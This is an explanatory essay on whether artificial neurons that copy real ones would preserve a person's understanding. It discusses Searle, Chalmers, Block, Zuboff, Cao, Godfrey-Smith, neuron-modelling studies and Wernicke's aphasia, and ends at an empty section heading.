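# Could Artificial Neurons Copy the Behaviour of Real Ones Without Understanding?

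## The question and the ideas it rests on

Neuron replacement is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. Surgeons replace a person's neurons, one after another, with artificial devices that respond to every signal as the originals did, and the question is what happens to the person's mind. It seems the person's behaviour should stay the same. Philosophers disagree about whether the person would still understand anything, and some deny that behaviour could stay the same if understanding were lost. The dispute goes back to an argument about computers that the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published in 1980, but it concerns brains at least as much as machines. The underlying question is whether a mind depends only on what the parts of a brain do, or also on what they are.

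### A patient with failing neurons

Suppose a patient's neurons are failing in Wernicke's area, a brain region that people rely on to understand speech. Without treatment, she would soon hear her sister ask whether she takes sugar in her tea and not understand the words. As each cell fails, her surgeons replace it with an artificial neuron connected to the same neighbours. Months later, when the work is complete, her sister asks whether she takes sugar. What will the patient say, and will she mean it?

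Gordon Swobe and Stathis Papaioannou, two contributors to the extropy-chat mailing list, argued over a similar patient. Swobe expected that the devices would not cure her trouble with meaning and that further surgery would only make it worse. Papaioannou (2010) replied in *The symbol grounding problem in strong AI* that if the devices did what the healthy neurons had done, her behaviour was guaranteed to stay the same.

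That reply starts from what a neuron receives and sends. Neighbouring neurons release chemicals called neurotransmitters onto it at junctions called synapses. These chemicals make the neuron more or less likely to fire, which means to send a brief electrical pulse along its length. When the pulse reaches the far end, the neuron releases neurotransmitters onto other cells. The neuron's input-output function is the rule that determines what it sends, given everything it has received so far.

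A replacement neuron has to follow the same rule. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, sketched how one might work. Tiny transducers convert electrical signals and chemical ions into a digital signal, a silicon chip computes on that signal, and the result goes back out in electrical and chemical form. Once two neighbouring neurons have both been replaced by chips, the surgeons can replace the chemical link between them with an ordinary digital connection. As the replaced region grows, chemical signalling remains only at its edge, where chips meet living cells.

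Devices can match their neurons more or less closely, but suppose that every device matches exactly. The living cells around the region then receive the same signals as they would from healthy neurons, so they fire in the same way, and so do the cells that move the patient's lips and tongue. She says "No sugar, thanks", as she would have with a healthy brain. None of these steps depends on what she understands, so whether she understands what she says remains an open question.

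### Functionalism, intentionality and consciousness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the doctrine that what makes something a thought, a desire or a pain is the role it plays in the system it belongs to, whatever its internal makeup. Pain, for example, might be the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to cause anxiety, a wish to be rid of it, and wincing or moaning. In humans, some kind of neural activity plays that role. If a silicon state played it in a Martian, the Martian would be in pain too. If understanding also depends only on causal role, and the devices preserve all the causal roles in the patient's brain, then she still understands her sister.

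Functionalism differs from behaviourism, the older view that a mental state is just a disposition to behave in certain ways. People can hide severe pain, and good actors can fake it convincingly, so behaviour alone seems a poor definition. Functionalists avoid this problem by including the causal relations among inner states in the definition. They also disagree with identity theorists, who hold that each type of mental state is a type of neural state. If identity theorists are right, it seems that a creature with a very different sort of brain could not share our sensations or beliefs, however similar its organisation. An identity theorist therefore has a reason to worry about the patient that a functionalist does not.

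She might lose what Searle usually called intentionality, the property of being about something. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, counted beliefs, desires and intentions as intentional states, but not anxiety or depression that isn't about anything in particular. The word "sugar" on a packet is about sugar, but only because people read it that way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle called this kind of meaning observer-relative and contrasted it with the intrinsic intentionality of a thought. After the operation, the patient's sister will still take the words "No sugar" to be about sugar. The worry is that they might be about sugar only because listeners take them that way.

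Understanding, in the sense that matters to the patient, is grasping what words or situations mean. A state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when seeing red or having a headache. "Understanding" has more than one sense, and whether every sense requires consciousness is disputed. People who reject Searle's view could hold that a program might understand language without being conscious, or that a sophisticated robot might have the consciousness of a dog and understand no language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* lists both options. Searle came to tie understanding and consciousness closely together. In 1980 he argued about understanding and intentionality, but by 2010 he was describing the same argument as one about "consciousness or intentionality", a step that the original argument does not directly support.

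The difference between understanding and experience matters because much of the later literature is about experience. Chalmers's example is a man at a basketball game who sees bright red and yellow uniforms and has a throbbing headache. An argument that such experiences would survive the replacement of neurons is relevant to whether the patient understands her sister's question only if experience and understanding occur together, or if a similar argument works for understanding.

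### From the Chinese Room to the replaced brain

In 1980, Searle argued against a claim he called strong AI, that a computer running the right program literally understands and has other mental states. He did not object to weak AI, which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to match symbols by shape alone and choose which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he does not understand them. A computer running the same rules as a program has nothing that he lacks in the room. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding,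 and so strong AI is false.

The most common objection is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, with its rules and paper, might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know what the Chinese word for hamburger meant.

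Some researchers at Berkeley and M.I.T. made another argument, which Searle called the brain simulator reply. The story-reading programs of the 1970s manipulated stored facts about restaurants and hamburgers. These researchers imagined a program that instead copies the actual sequence of nerve firings in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it. If we deny that a machine running this program understands the story, they argued, we seem forced to deny that the Chinese speaker does, since both are doing the same thing at the level of the synapses.

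Searle replied by changing the thought experiment. The man in the room now operates a set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. The rules tell him which valves to turn, and the Chinese answer comes out at the far end. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the formal pattern of the firings but leaves out what matters, the brain's causal power to produce intentional states. Ten years later, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, he compared such a program with a computer simulation of burning petrol, which will not power a car.

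The water pipes are weaker evidence than the original room. In the room, Searle would know from his own case whether he understood Chinese. With the pipes, he only turns valves for a much larger system, so the argument relies on the intuition that waterworks do not understand things. Chalmers distrusts intuitions of this kind because the fact that 10<sup>11</sup> neurons give rise to experience seems just as odd.

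Neuron replacement makes that intuition harder to rely on, because the devices are inside a living head, they deliver real neurotransmitters to real cells, and the resulting person looks and talks like someone we know. Responding to Searle in 1980, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn asked what would happen if chips with the same input-output functions replaced more and more of your brain cells. He suggested that, on Searle's view, you would probably keep speaking exactly as you do now, except that "you would eventually stop meaning anything by it".

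A further case, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, combines the Chinese Room with brain surgery. A man named Otto has a disease that disables his neurons one by one, and surgeons fit an artificial neuron beside each. Neither Otto nor Searle knows that Searle is operating these devices by radio from the Chinese Room. When Otto's living cells stimulate a device, a light goes on in the room, Searle works valves and switches following the program, and the device releases its neurotransmitters. Otto's friends notice no difference. It is much less clear what Otto would notice, or when. Searle has no idea what Otto is talking about, but this does little to show that understanding is absent, because no single neuron understands English either, as the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland pointed out in defence of brain-like machines.

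### Three senses of "could"

"Could the patient talk normally and understand nothing?" is at least three questions, because "could" has at least three senses that matter to it.

The weakest is conceivability. A situation is conceivable if one can describe it in full without contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* defines it as conceivable if nobody can know a priori, by reasoning without evidence from the world, that it is false. Gold with atomic number 78 is conceivable in this sense, because chemists had to investigate gold to find out that its number is 79.

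Metaphysical possibility is the widest kind of possibility that concerns how things could really have been, rather than what we can rule out by thinking. Many philosophers, following Saul Kripke, hold that gold with atomic number 78 is metaphysically impossible, because a substance with that number would not be gold, however much it looked like it. Travel faster than light is the usual example of something metaphysically possible. The laws of nature forbid it, but on a common view those laws could have been different.

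Natural possibility is narrower still, and covers only what the actual laws of nature allow. Those laws allow a flight from London to New York in under an hour, so it is naturally possible even though nobody has engineered a plane that fast. Chalmers thinks the patient's operation is naturally possible too. Practical problems, such as a lack of room in the skull for the chips, may put it beyond any surgeon, but he sees no law of nature against it.

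Some philosophers would merge these categories. Necessitarians about laws think that the laws of nature hold in every metaphysically possible world, so travel faster than light is possible only in the first sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) sets out their arguments. Chalmers argues that whatever is conceivable, in a suitably strict sense, is metaphysically possible. Anyone who moves from one sense to another therefore needs to argue for the move.

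People in this dispute often move from what is conceivable to what the laws of nature permit without giving an argument. Searle called it "both conceptually and empirically possible" for something to do what people can do, at least within one area, and have no intentionality. His example was his desk adding machine. Since the machine exists, if it does lack intentionality, it shows that the actual laws allow one narrow capacity without it. It does not show this for a whole human brain copied cell by cell. For that, Searle needs his thought experiments about the Chinese room and the water pipes, and a critic can accept both as coherent while doubting that the laws of nature permit the outcome he describes.

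Chalmers argues that, under the actual laws of nature, any system with the same fine-grained causal organisation as a conscious being has the same kind of experiences. He grants that a copy without experience may be logically possible. That would be enough to refute some strong forms of functionalism, including the view that causal roles give the meaning of our words for mental states, but it would not refute his own principle. Similarly, he remarks, a world without relativity is intelligible, and this doesn't count against Einstein's theory. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, also notes that the principle allows for worlds with other laws, where two systems share their organisation but differ in experience because they are made of different materials. Imagining that the patient talks without having any experience is therefore no objection to Chalmers, unless there is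 also some reason to think this could happen under the actual laws.

### Three answers

Searle thinks the mismatch is possible. The patient might go on talking to her sister as before while the words meant nothing to her. Chalmers's reasoning about experience, if applied to understanding, implies that the mismatch is naturally impossible, because devices that preserved the organisation of her brain would also preserve her understanding. Swobe thinks the mismatch is impossible because conscious experience helps to determine what neurons do, so devices without it could not go on responding as neurons do, and her behaviour would change.

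Searle and Chalmers can both accept the story, in which every device matches its neuron, and disagree about how it ends, but Swobe rejects the story itself. In an exchange with Papaioannou (2009, *The symbol grounding problem in strong AI*), Swobe objected that anyone who expects such devices to behave normally has "short-circuited the feedback loop between experience and behavior". René Descartes held a distantly related view in the seventeenth century. He thought that no machine could use language as flexibly as people do, and that a human body without its mind might still walk or sing mindlessly, but its behaviour would soon show that the mind was missing. Papaioannou replied that Swobe's position is consistent, but that if no computing device can stand in for a neuron, something in the physics of neurons must be beyond computation, and there is no evidence that anything is.

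## What it means to match a neuron's behaviour, and whether it can be done

One can prove something close to Papaioannou's claim that the patient's behaviour would stay the same. But the proof needs a strict definition of matching, and some philosophers doubt that anything except a living cell could meet it.

### Matching the neurons and matching the person

Unit-level matching requires every replacement neuron the surgeons install in the patient's brain to have the same input-output function as the neuron it replaced. Person-level matching requires only that her outward behaviour stay the same. If someone moved her lips and tongue by remote control, perfectly imitating what she would have said, her speech would match at the person level even if the neurons in her speech areas did nothing.

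Chalmers calls the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts its functional organisation. A description of this organisation lists the system's components and the states each can be in. It also specifies how each component's state depends on the earlier states of all the components and on inputs from outside, and how the system's outputs depend on those earlier states. It does not include what the components are made of.

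Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share this organisation and are in corresponding states. Chalmers adds the second condition because your sleeping twin might share your organisation, but does not share your experiences.

One can describe a brain in more or less detail. At a very coarse level, it has just two components, the left and right hemispheres. Chalmers chooses a level detailed enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation, and thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough. If glial cells, the other main type of brain cell, turn out to affect the processing, he counts them as components too, so the surgeons have to replace them as well.

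### Why behaviour stays the same

We can compare two ways the patient's life might go. In one she keeps a healthy brain, and in the other, at a certain moment, surgeons replace some of its neurons with devices that match them at the unit level. Everything else is the same at that moment. We divide time into steps shorter than the time a signal takes to travel from one unit to the next, and ignore random variation for now.

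1. At the start, the signals on their way between units are the same in both lives, and each device is in the state that corresponds to its neuron's.
2. Suppose that all signals have been the same in both lives up to some step. Then every unit has received the same input in both.
3. Each living cell still follows its old rule, because nobody has changed it. Each device follows the rule of the neuron it replaced. So every unit sends the same signals at the next step.
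4. The surgeons have not touched her muscles, her ears or her sister either. The same signals reach her muscles, so she says the same words, her sister gives the same answer, and her ears send the same signals back to her brain.
5. The signals are therefore the same at the start, and whenever they have been the same up to one step they are the same at the next. It follows that they are the same at every step, and so is everything she does.

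The argument is a proof by mathematical induction. If *h* is everything a unit has received so far and *F* is its input-output function, the unit next sends *F*(*h*), so two units with the same *F* and *h* send the same output. A device installed today has not received what the neuron received over the past forty years, so its starting state has to leave it as ready to respond as those years left the neuron.

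The proof also assumes that the input-output function covers every way a unit and its surroundings affect each other. A device that sent perfect spikes but ran hot would not satisfy this assumption, since the heat might change how neighbouring cells fire.

### A loop of three neurons

A small example shows how the proof works. Neuron A sends spikes to B, B sends them to C, and C sends them back to A. A also receives spikes from a sense organ, and C also makes a muscle twitch. Each neuron holds an electrical charge. When the charge reaches 10, the neuron fires and the charge drops to 0. An incoming spike adds 10 to the charge of A or C, so a single spike makes either of them fire. It adds only 6 to B's charge, so B fires on every second spike it receives. Each spike takes one time step to arrive.

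Now replace B with a chip that counts incoming spikes instead of holding this kind of charge. It fires when the count reaches 2, then resets to 0. A charge of 0 in the neuron corresponds to a count of 0 in the chip, and a charge of 6 to a count of 1. Suppose everything starts at 0 and spikes from the sense organ reach A at steps 1 and 2.

| Step | A | Charge, if B is a neuron | Count, if B is a chip | B | C and the muscle |
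|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fires | 0 | 0 | silent | silent |
| 2 | fires | 6 | 1 | silent | silent |
| 3 | silent | 12, then 0 | 2, then 0 | fires | silent |
| 4 | silent | 0 | 0 | silent | fires |
| 5 | fires | 0 | 0 | silent | silent |
| 6 | silent | 6 | 1 | silent | silent |

After step 6, the loop stays silent until the sense organ sends another spike. The muscle has twitched once, at step 4, and would have done so with either version of B.

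If the surgeons had switched the chip on with its count at 1, it would have had the right rule but the wrong starting state. It would have fired at steps 2 and 5, and the muscle would have twitched at steps 3 and 6.

Small errors in the rule can matter too. Suppose each spike added 5 to the charge of a living B, so that two spikes were just enough to make it fire. A chip that behaved as if each spike added 4.9 would be wrong by only 2 per cent, but it would reach 9.8 and not fire, so the muscle would not move. In a large brain many such errors might cancel out, but the proof does not guarantee that they would.

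### Noisy neurons

Real neurons are noisy, so one that receives the same input twice may fire the first time and not the second. The input-output function therefore has to give the probability of each possible output. A device matches a neuron if its probabilities are the same as the neuron's after any given history. If neighbouring neurons tend to misfire together, their replacements must tend to as well.

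The proof then works for probabilities. The probability of any whole course of events is the product of the probabilities of each step given the steps before it, and these are equal in the two lives. The patient might not say exactly what she would have said with a healthy brain, but each possible reply is as likely as it would have been with one.

Suppose, for example, that B fails one time in five when it ought to fire. The muscle will then twitch in 80 per cent of runs, whether we use B or an equally unreliable chip. If we compare one run using the neuron with one using the chip, the muscle does the same thing in both only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Two runs using the neuron would agree at the same rate.

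Chalmers thinks a looser match would do, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) reports his argument in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*. Because of noise, a neuron's output can fall anywhere within a certain band. A device whose output falls within that band does something the neuron could just as well have done, so a close approximation is enough to copy our cognitive capacities. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons also change as a result of their own normal activity, and that comparing single operations misses how these effects build up over time.

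The loop partly supports him. A chip that never failed would stay within the band on every run, but over a hundred runs the muscle would twitch a hundred times instead of about eighty. A device with the right probabilities avoids this problem, though it also has to copy how those probabilities change with use.

### Block's list of replies

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every conversation that could be typed within an hour and in which one party always answers sensibly. The list is finite because people can type only finitely many things in that time. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random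 and prints its second sentence. After the person replies, the machine picks from the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far and prints the fourth.

Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. The man plays brilliantly, but his method would work just as well if he knew nothing about strategy.

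Such a machine could in principle control a whole body. Michael Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, imagines replacing a person's brain with a computer that contains a huge number of spreadsheets. At each moment the computer finds the current state of the sense organs in the first column. The second column lists the signals to send to the muscles, and the third the number of the sheet to open next. Changing sheets lets the response depend on what has happened before, which is necessary for the person to seem to learn. No one will ever build this computer, because it would need too many entries. If people could choose from just 1,000 sentences at each turn of a conversation, fifty turns would allow 10<sup>150</sup> different sequences, and the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

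The spreadsheet computer matches the patient at the person level. It also matches at the unit level if we treat the whole brain as one unit, since it has the same input-output function as the brain. Unit-level matching therefore means little until we say how large the units are. If they are neurons, the computer does not match, because nothing in it corresponds to a particular neuron in the patient's Wernicke's area. It is then not her functional isomorph at that level, so Chalmers's principle does not imply that it has experiences like hers.

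The same problem arises inside a neuron. In principle, a chip could store a table of one neuron's responses to every possible history of input. The chip would match the neuron's behaviour, and the proof would apply to it, but its inner workings need not resemble the cell's. Anyone who thinks those workings matter to understanding will want the surgeons to copy parts smaller than a whole neuron.

Pelczar concludes the opposite, that the person with the spreadsheet brain does have beliefs and intelligence. He argues that our cognitive features are whatever is primarily responsible for the behaviour we normally take as evidence of a mind, and that this is the way the brain's outputs depend on its inputs. On his view, having beliefs is having the right input-output properties, and the wiring matters only because it produces them. One can object to the word "primarily". The brain's input-output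 properties are what it would do in response to each input, and the wiring explains why it would do so. If beliefs are supposed to explain behaviour, one might look for them in the wiring. Pelczar admits that his critics can make this reply, but he thinks their reasons for requiring a particular kind of wiring are inadequate.

### Zuboff's recordings

In Arnold Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain*, scientists keep a young man's brain alive in a bath and give him pleasant experiences by stimulating his neurons. A watchman falls into the bath and splits the brain in two. The scientists consider joining the halves with wires, but signals would take slightly too long to cross. So they attach a cartridge to each half, programmed in advance with the impulses that half would have received from the other. Each half now fires exactly as it would have in a whole brain, though neither affects the other.

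A sceptic called Cassander asks whether causal connection might be essential to the experience, but the others ignore him. Over the next thousand years their successors divide the brain further, until each neuron lies in its own bath with its own cartridge. An attendant called Spoilar then argues that if the neurons need not affect one another, a single neuron of each type, firing once, should be enough for every possible experience. Ordinary people's heads already contain plenty of such firings, he says, so the project is pointless.

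The three-neuron loop shows why matching a neuron's behaviour in one run is not enough. Suppose the surgeons replace B with a device programmed to fire at step 3, whatever it receives. In the run in the table, this device does everything the living neuron would do. But if the sense organ had sent A only one spike, at step 1, the charge in the living neuron would have reached only 6, and the neuron would not have fired. The device would still fire at step 3, making the muscle twitch unnecessarily.

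For this reason, an input-output function has to cover inputs that never arrive. Chalmers's dependency relations include the same requirement, because they cover how each component would respond if its neighbours were in other states. In Zuboff's story, the neurons are still alive and would respond to different input, but the cartridges would supply the same input whatever the other neurons did. So although every neuron fires as it should, the arrangement lacks the organisation of the original brain.

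In comments published with the story, Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter add that it makes the cartridges sound much too simple. They compare the cartridges to ones that supply a television with ten channels of invented programmes. Somebody would have to work out every signal beforehand, which would be impossible in practice without the real world to draw on. Whoever prepared a recording of the patient's neurons would likewise need to know in advance every remark her sister was going to make.

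### What a device would have to copy

The surgeons' task would be easier if they could ignore everything except spikes. *Is the mind a program?* asks whether a description of the brain in terms of spikes alone is causally closed, meaning that no other details are needed to predict the next spikes. If it isn't, a device that copies only a neuron's spikes does not match the neuron's behaviour.

The philosopher Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, lists many other things that neurons do. Timing matters, for example, because we partly define what people do by how quickly they do it. If the patient took an hour to say that she didn't want sugar, she would not be behaving as before. A neuron also doesn't always act as a single unit. A dendrite, one of the branches on which it receives signals, can produce a local spike and release neurotransmitters nearby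 with little or no effect on the cell body. A chip that fired only when the whole neuron would have fired would not reproduce this local activity.

Some signals do not go through synapses. Godfrey-Smith quotes a passage in which Block mentions neurotransmitters that spread slowly through the fluid between cells, and gap junctions, which let many types of molecule pass straight from one neuron to the next. Block thought these might be difficult or impossible to simulate in real time in a small space, but he assumed for the sake of argument that surgeons could replace the neurons. Cao also points to nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses through the brain and affects cells there.

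Cao argues more broadly that evolution did not keep signalling separate from metabolism, the chemical activity that keeps a cell alive. ATP, for instance, supplies cells with energy, but neurons and astrocytes, a type of glial cell, also use it as a signal. A chip that runs on electricity would not need ATP for energy, but it would still have to release and detect it. Substitutes may not work, because neurons respond to the related molecules adenosine and guanosine, but the effects of these two only partly overlap. Astrocytes also help to regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, such as the startle response.

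Learning makes the task harder. Cao suggests that we count a neuron's internal changes as part of its output, because they alter how it will respond later. Some of these changes are physical, as the neuron can gain and lose connections while the brain learns. A cortical neuron receives input from roughly 10,000 axons, the fibres that carry spikes away from other neurons, according to David Beniaguev's *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023). About 100,000 axons are close enough to be available for connection. A device with fixed wires could match the neuron's behaviour for a few hours, then fail to match it as the connections changed. Cao grants that we can perhaps ignore learning over a few hundred milliseconds, though even then a neuron's ability to adjust itself may help to keep it stable.

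Large groups of neurons also produce rhythmic electrical activity, or brain waves. Godfrey-Smith thinks these waves matter to experience, and describes work on flies by Martyna Grabowska and colleagues. The researchers showed flies a large object and a small one, flickering at different rates, so that they could tell from a fly's brain activity which object it was attending to. Flies usually prefer the larger one. After the researchers used a reward circuit to make the smaller object more attractive, the flies were more likely to attend to it, and a faster rhythm in their brains became locked in time to its flicker.

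This links the rhythm to attention, but it does not settle what a replacement neuron must do. The waves depend partly on ion movements too weak to set off a spike, and a chip that sent only spikes would leave these out. The chip would then fail to match the neuron's behaviour if the waves influence when neurons fire, but if they are only a side effect of the neurons' activity, the rest of the brain would carry on as before without them.

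### How close the models have come

Predicting a neuron's spikes, at least, seems manageable. In a 2021 study that forms part of his thesis, Beniaguev, with Idan Segev and Michael London, started with a detailed simulation of a type of large neuron from layer 5 of the cortex. The simulation uses many equations to calculate the electrical activity throughout the cell and its branches. They fed the simulation many patterns of incoming spikes and trained artificial neural networks to predict when it would fire, to the nearest millisecond.

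A network needed between five and eight layers to match the simulated cell's behaviour closely. It also did well on inputs very unlike its training inputs. Without NMDA receptors in the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Most of the difficulty came from how these receptors interact with the shape of the cell's branches.

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) presents a much smaller model of the same simulated cell, which receives spikes through 1,278 input channels. The earlier network needed about 10 million adjustable numbers to reach the accuracy standard that Beniaguev's group had set. The new model, which keeps a set of slowly fading memories of past input, needed about 53,000, and a version that first added up neighbouring inputs needed about 8,000. So the patient's chips might not need much computing power to compute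 when to fire.

The standard is high, but a model can meet it without matching the cell's behaviour. The model must have a 99.1 per cent chance of giving a higher score to a random moment when the cell fires than to a random moment when it does not. If a cell fires once in a second, about nine of the 999 silent milliseconds would, on average, score higher than the one in which it fires. In the three-neuron loop, a single spike at the wrong time was enough to change what the muscle did. Fitting one cell at a time does not show whether a brain would tolerate errors of this size in billions of neurons at once.

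Both groups were also copying a simulation. The data contain incoming spikes, outgoing spikes and the voltage in the cell body, so a model can fit them perfectly without releasing nitric oxide, exchanging molecules through gap junctions or growing a new connection. The results are evidence against the idea that a neuron's spiking is too complicated to compute, but they are not evidence that a chip could replace a living cell.

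### Could anything but a cell do it?

Cao thinks an artificial device is unlikely to match a neuron's behaviour. To replace a neuron, a device needs to have the right effects on everything around it and change in the right ways over time. In a real neuron, these effects depend on many chemical processes that serve several purposes at once. The more of them a device has to reproduce, the fewer materials could do the job, given the chemistry of the actual world. Cao uses colour as an example. Being greyish-pink is not part of what a brain does, but probably no set of green materials could do exactly what a brain does.

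Computing the chemistry instead of reproducing it may not help. Cao notes that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation, and a chip would have to keep up with the patient's brain while fitting inside her skull. This argument concerns speed and space and does not depend on the stronger claim that what neurons do is uncomputable. It is most convincing if the device has to track individual molecules, which the work on spikes suggests is unnecessary for some purposes.

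Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argues that whether two systems do "the same thing" depends on how finely we describe them. A robot and a person may both perceive and learn, but a living cell also maintains itself, and its activity changes how it behaves afterwards, whereas engineers design computers to change as little as possible through use. He infers that chips would not do all the same things as neurons. As the surgeons replaced more of the patient's brain, the way it worked would change more and more, and so would her behaviour, if only in the timing of her words and how they varied from one occasion to the next.

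Other writers question how much this rules out. *Minds, machines, and molecules* argues that some existing machines already have the fine-grained features that Godfrey-Smith considers important. Rosenberg (2018) argues in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?* that Godfrey-Smith fails to explain experience in terms of living activity, largely because of the nature of metabolism and the way it divides into modules. Godfrey-Smith does not insist on particular molecules and allows that something artificial might do what a cell does, but he thinks it would have to be much more like a living thing than an ordinary computer is.

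It is also unclear how fine the match needs to be. Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who points out that living things keep working in much the same way while their parts constantly change, as a tornado keeps its spiral shape. If the pattern that matters is like this, a device could get many molecular details wrong and still preserve it. Chalmers requires only enough detail to fix how a person is disposed to behave. Godfrey-Smith replies that this does not settle how much detail is needed, because behaviour too can be the same at one level of detail and different at another. For example, the patient may say "No sugar, thanks" with either brain, but a few milliseconds later with one of them.

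Chalmers has a simpler reply to anyone who says that silicon cannot do what a neuron does. His principle concerns only systems with the same organisation. If no silicon system can have the organisation of a brain, silicon systems are irrelevant to whether the principle is true. Mogensen points out that the principle would hold even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons, glia and similar cells to support a conscious mind. Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with the principle, since she asks only whether different materials could have the same organisation.

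This reply protects the principle but makes it less useful for deciding what would happen to the patient. If her chips cannot match her neurons, the principle no longer implies that her experience would survive. Searle's side also cannot use her as an example of someone who understands nothing even though all her neurons have perfect stand-ins. With devices that match only roughly, she might still talk much as she did before, but the proof does not guarantee that she will go on doing so, and Chalmers's principle does not settle whether she understands what she says.

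## Which kinds of understanding could go missing

Suppose the patient's devices do match her neurons, in chemistry and learning as well as spikes. She then talks as she would have with a healthy brain. Whether she understands her sister depends on what understanding is, and philosophers disagree about that. Some think it is an ability to respond well. Others think it depends on how a person's mental states affect one another, on what connects those states with the world, or on being conscious of what words mean. Matched devices guarantee understanding in some of these senses but not all.

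### Wernicke's aphasia

People with damage to Wernicke's area sometimes lose much of their ability to understand speech but go on talking fluently. Doctors call this Wernicke's aphasia, after Carl Wernicke, who described it in 1874. His most famous patient, according to *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150*, was Susanne Rother, a 75-year-old woman who had had a stroke. She had trouble understanding words and spoke fluently but with errors.

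According to StatPearls (2024), a medical reference work, patients speak at a normal speed, with normal rhythm and grammar, but may say "watch" or "dock" when they mean "clock". In severe cases they invent words, and listeners can hardly follow them. Patients generally do not notice their mistakes. In an example from another StatPearls page, an examiner asks what a patient is doing today, and the patient replies, "We stayed with the water today."

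Doctors test comprehension with commands, starting with easy ones such as "close your eyes" and moving on to harder ones such as "touch your right ear with your left hand". *Audiovisual integration of speech in a patient with Broca's Aphasia* describes a Danish-speaking man, MK, who scored 48 out of 60 on a test of spoken questions but got "Is a dog larger than a horse?" wrong. He could follow "Point with the pen to the book" but not "Point to the book with the pen", because he always used the objects in the order he heard them.

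Such problems can escape notice in casual conversation. For *Speech and Language Therapists' Views and Experiences* (2026), Williams, Bell and colleagues interviewed fifteen therapists in England and Wales. The therapists described patients who hid their difficulties by doing most of the talking and relying on gestures and other cues. One patient could not follow a direct command "but socially did incredibly well".

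The patient with matched devices would do well on the commands too. Her devices respond to any question as her neurons would have, so she would touch her right ear with her left hand when asked and say that horses are larger than dogs. The aphasia cases do not show that her behaviour would change if she stopped understanding, because a stroke stops cells from sending their usual signals, while her devices go on sending them.

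Researchers also disagree about whether the trouble in Wernicke's aphasia lies with meanings, the sounds of speech or both. *Language and language disorders* quotes a definition of aphasia as a breakdown in the two-way translation between thoughts and language. If that definition is right, someone who cannot follow a question about sugar may still know what sugar is. MK, for example, could sometimes write down a word he could not say, and then read it aloud.

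### Understanding as an ability

A doctor who asks a patient to touch her ear is testing an ability. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle held in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that understanding is an ability, "a part of knowing how". Someone who understands a game of chess can tell a clever move from a stupid one, which takes some of the same skill as playing.

A single correct response does not show that someone has the ability. A parrot may squawk "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated premises that imply it. A soldier may hit the bull's eye by luck. To find out whether he can shoot, we watch his next few shots, see how he copes when the wind changes, and listen to the advice he gives his neighbour. Ryle thought that statements about people's minds are mostly statements about what they can do and would do in situations like these.

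The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) suggested a test of the same kind. He was answering Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet, which begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing noted that oral examinations are already used to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He did not define understanding as passing the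 test. He also accepted that consciousness is mysterious, but thought we could judge whether machines think without solving the mystery.

Ryle's best argument is against the view that a hidden inner event turns mere talk into sensible talk. Suppose such an event occurs whenever the patient answers her sister intelligently. We can then ask what makes the event itself intelligent rather than confused. If the answer is another hidden event, the same question arises again. If the answer is that the event leads her to say and do sensible things in many situations, we might as well have started with those abilities.

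The main objection is that something can have the ability for the wrong reasons. Block's machine, which looks up its replies in an enormous list, could pass an hour of Turing's questioning. Ryle cannot easily deny that it understands, because he says we are asking about capacities, not causes. A critic will say that understanding is different from the ability, even if the ability is good evidence of understanding in people because they do not work like Block's machine.

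If Ryle is right, the patient still understands her sister, because she can still do everything that a person who understands the question can do. But Ryle also thinks people are using their abilities when they think silently and hear words in their heads. If hearing these words is partly an experience, unit-level matching by itself guarantees only that she can give the answer afterwards, not that she still hears words in her head.

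### Understanding as a role among other states

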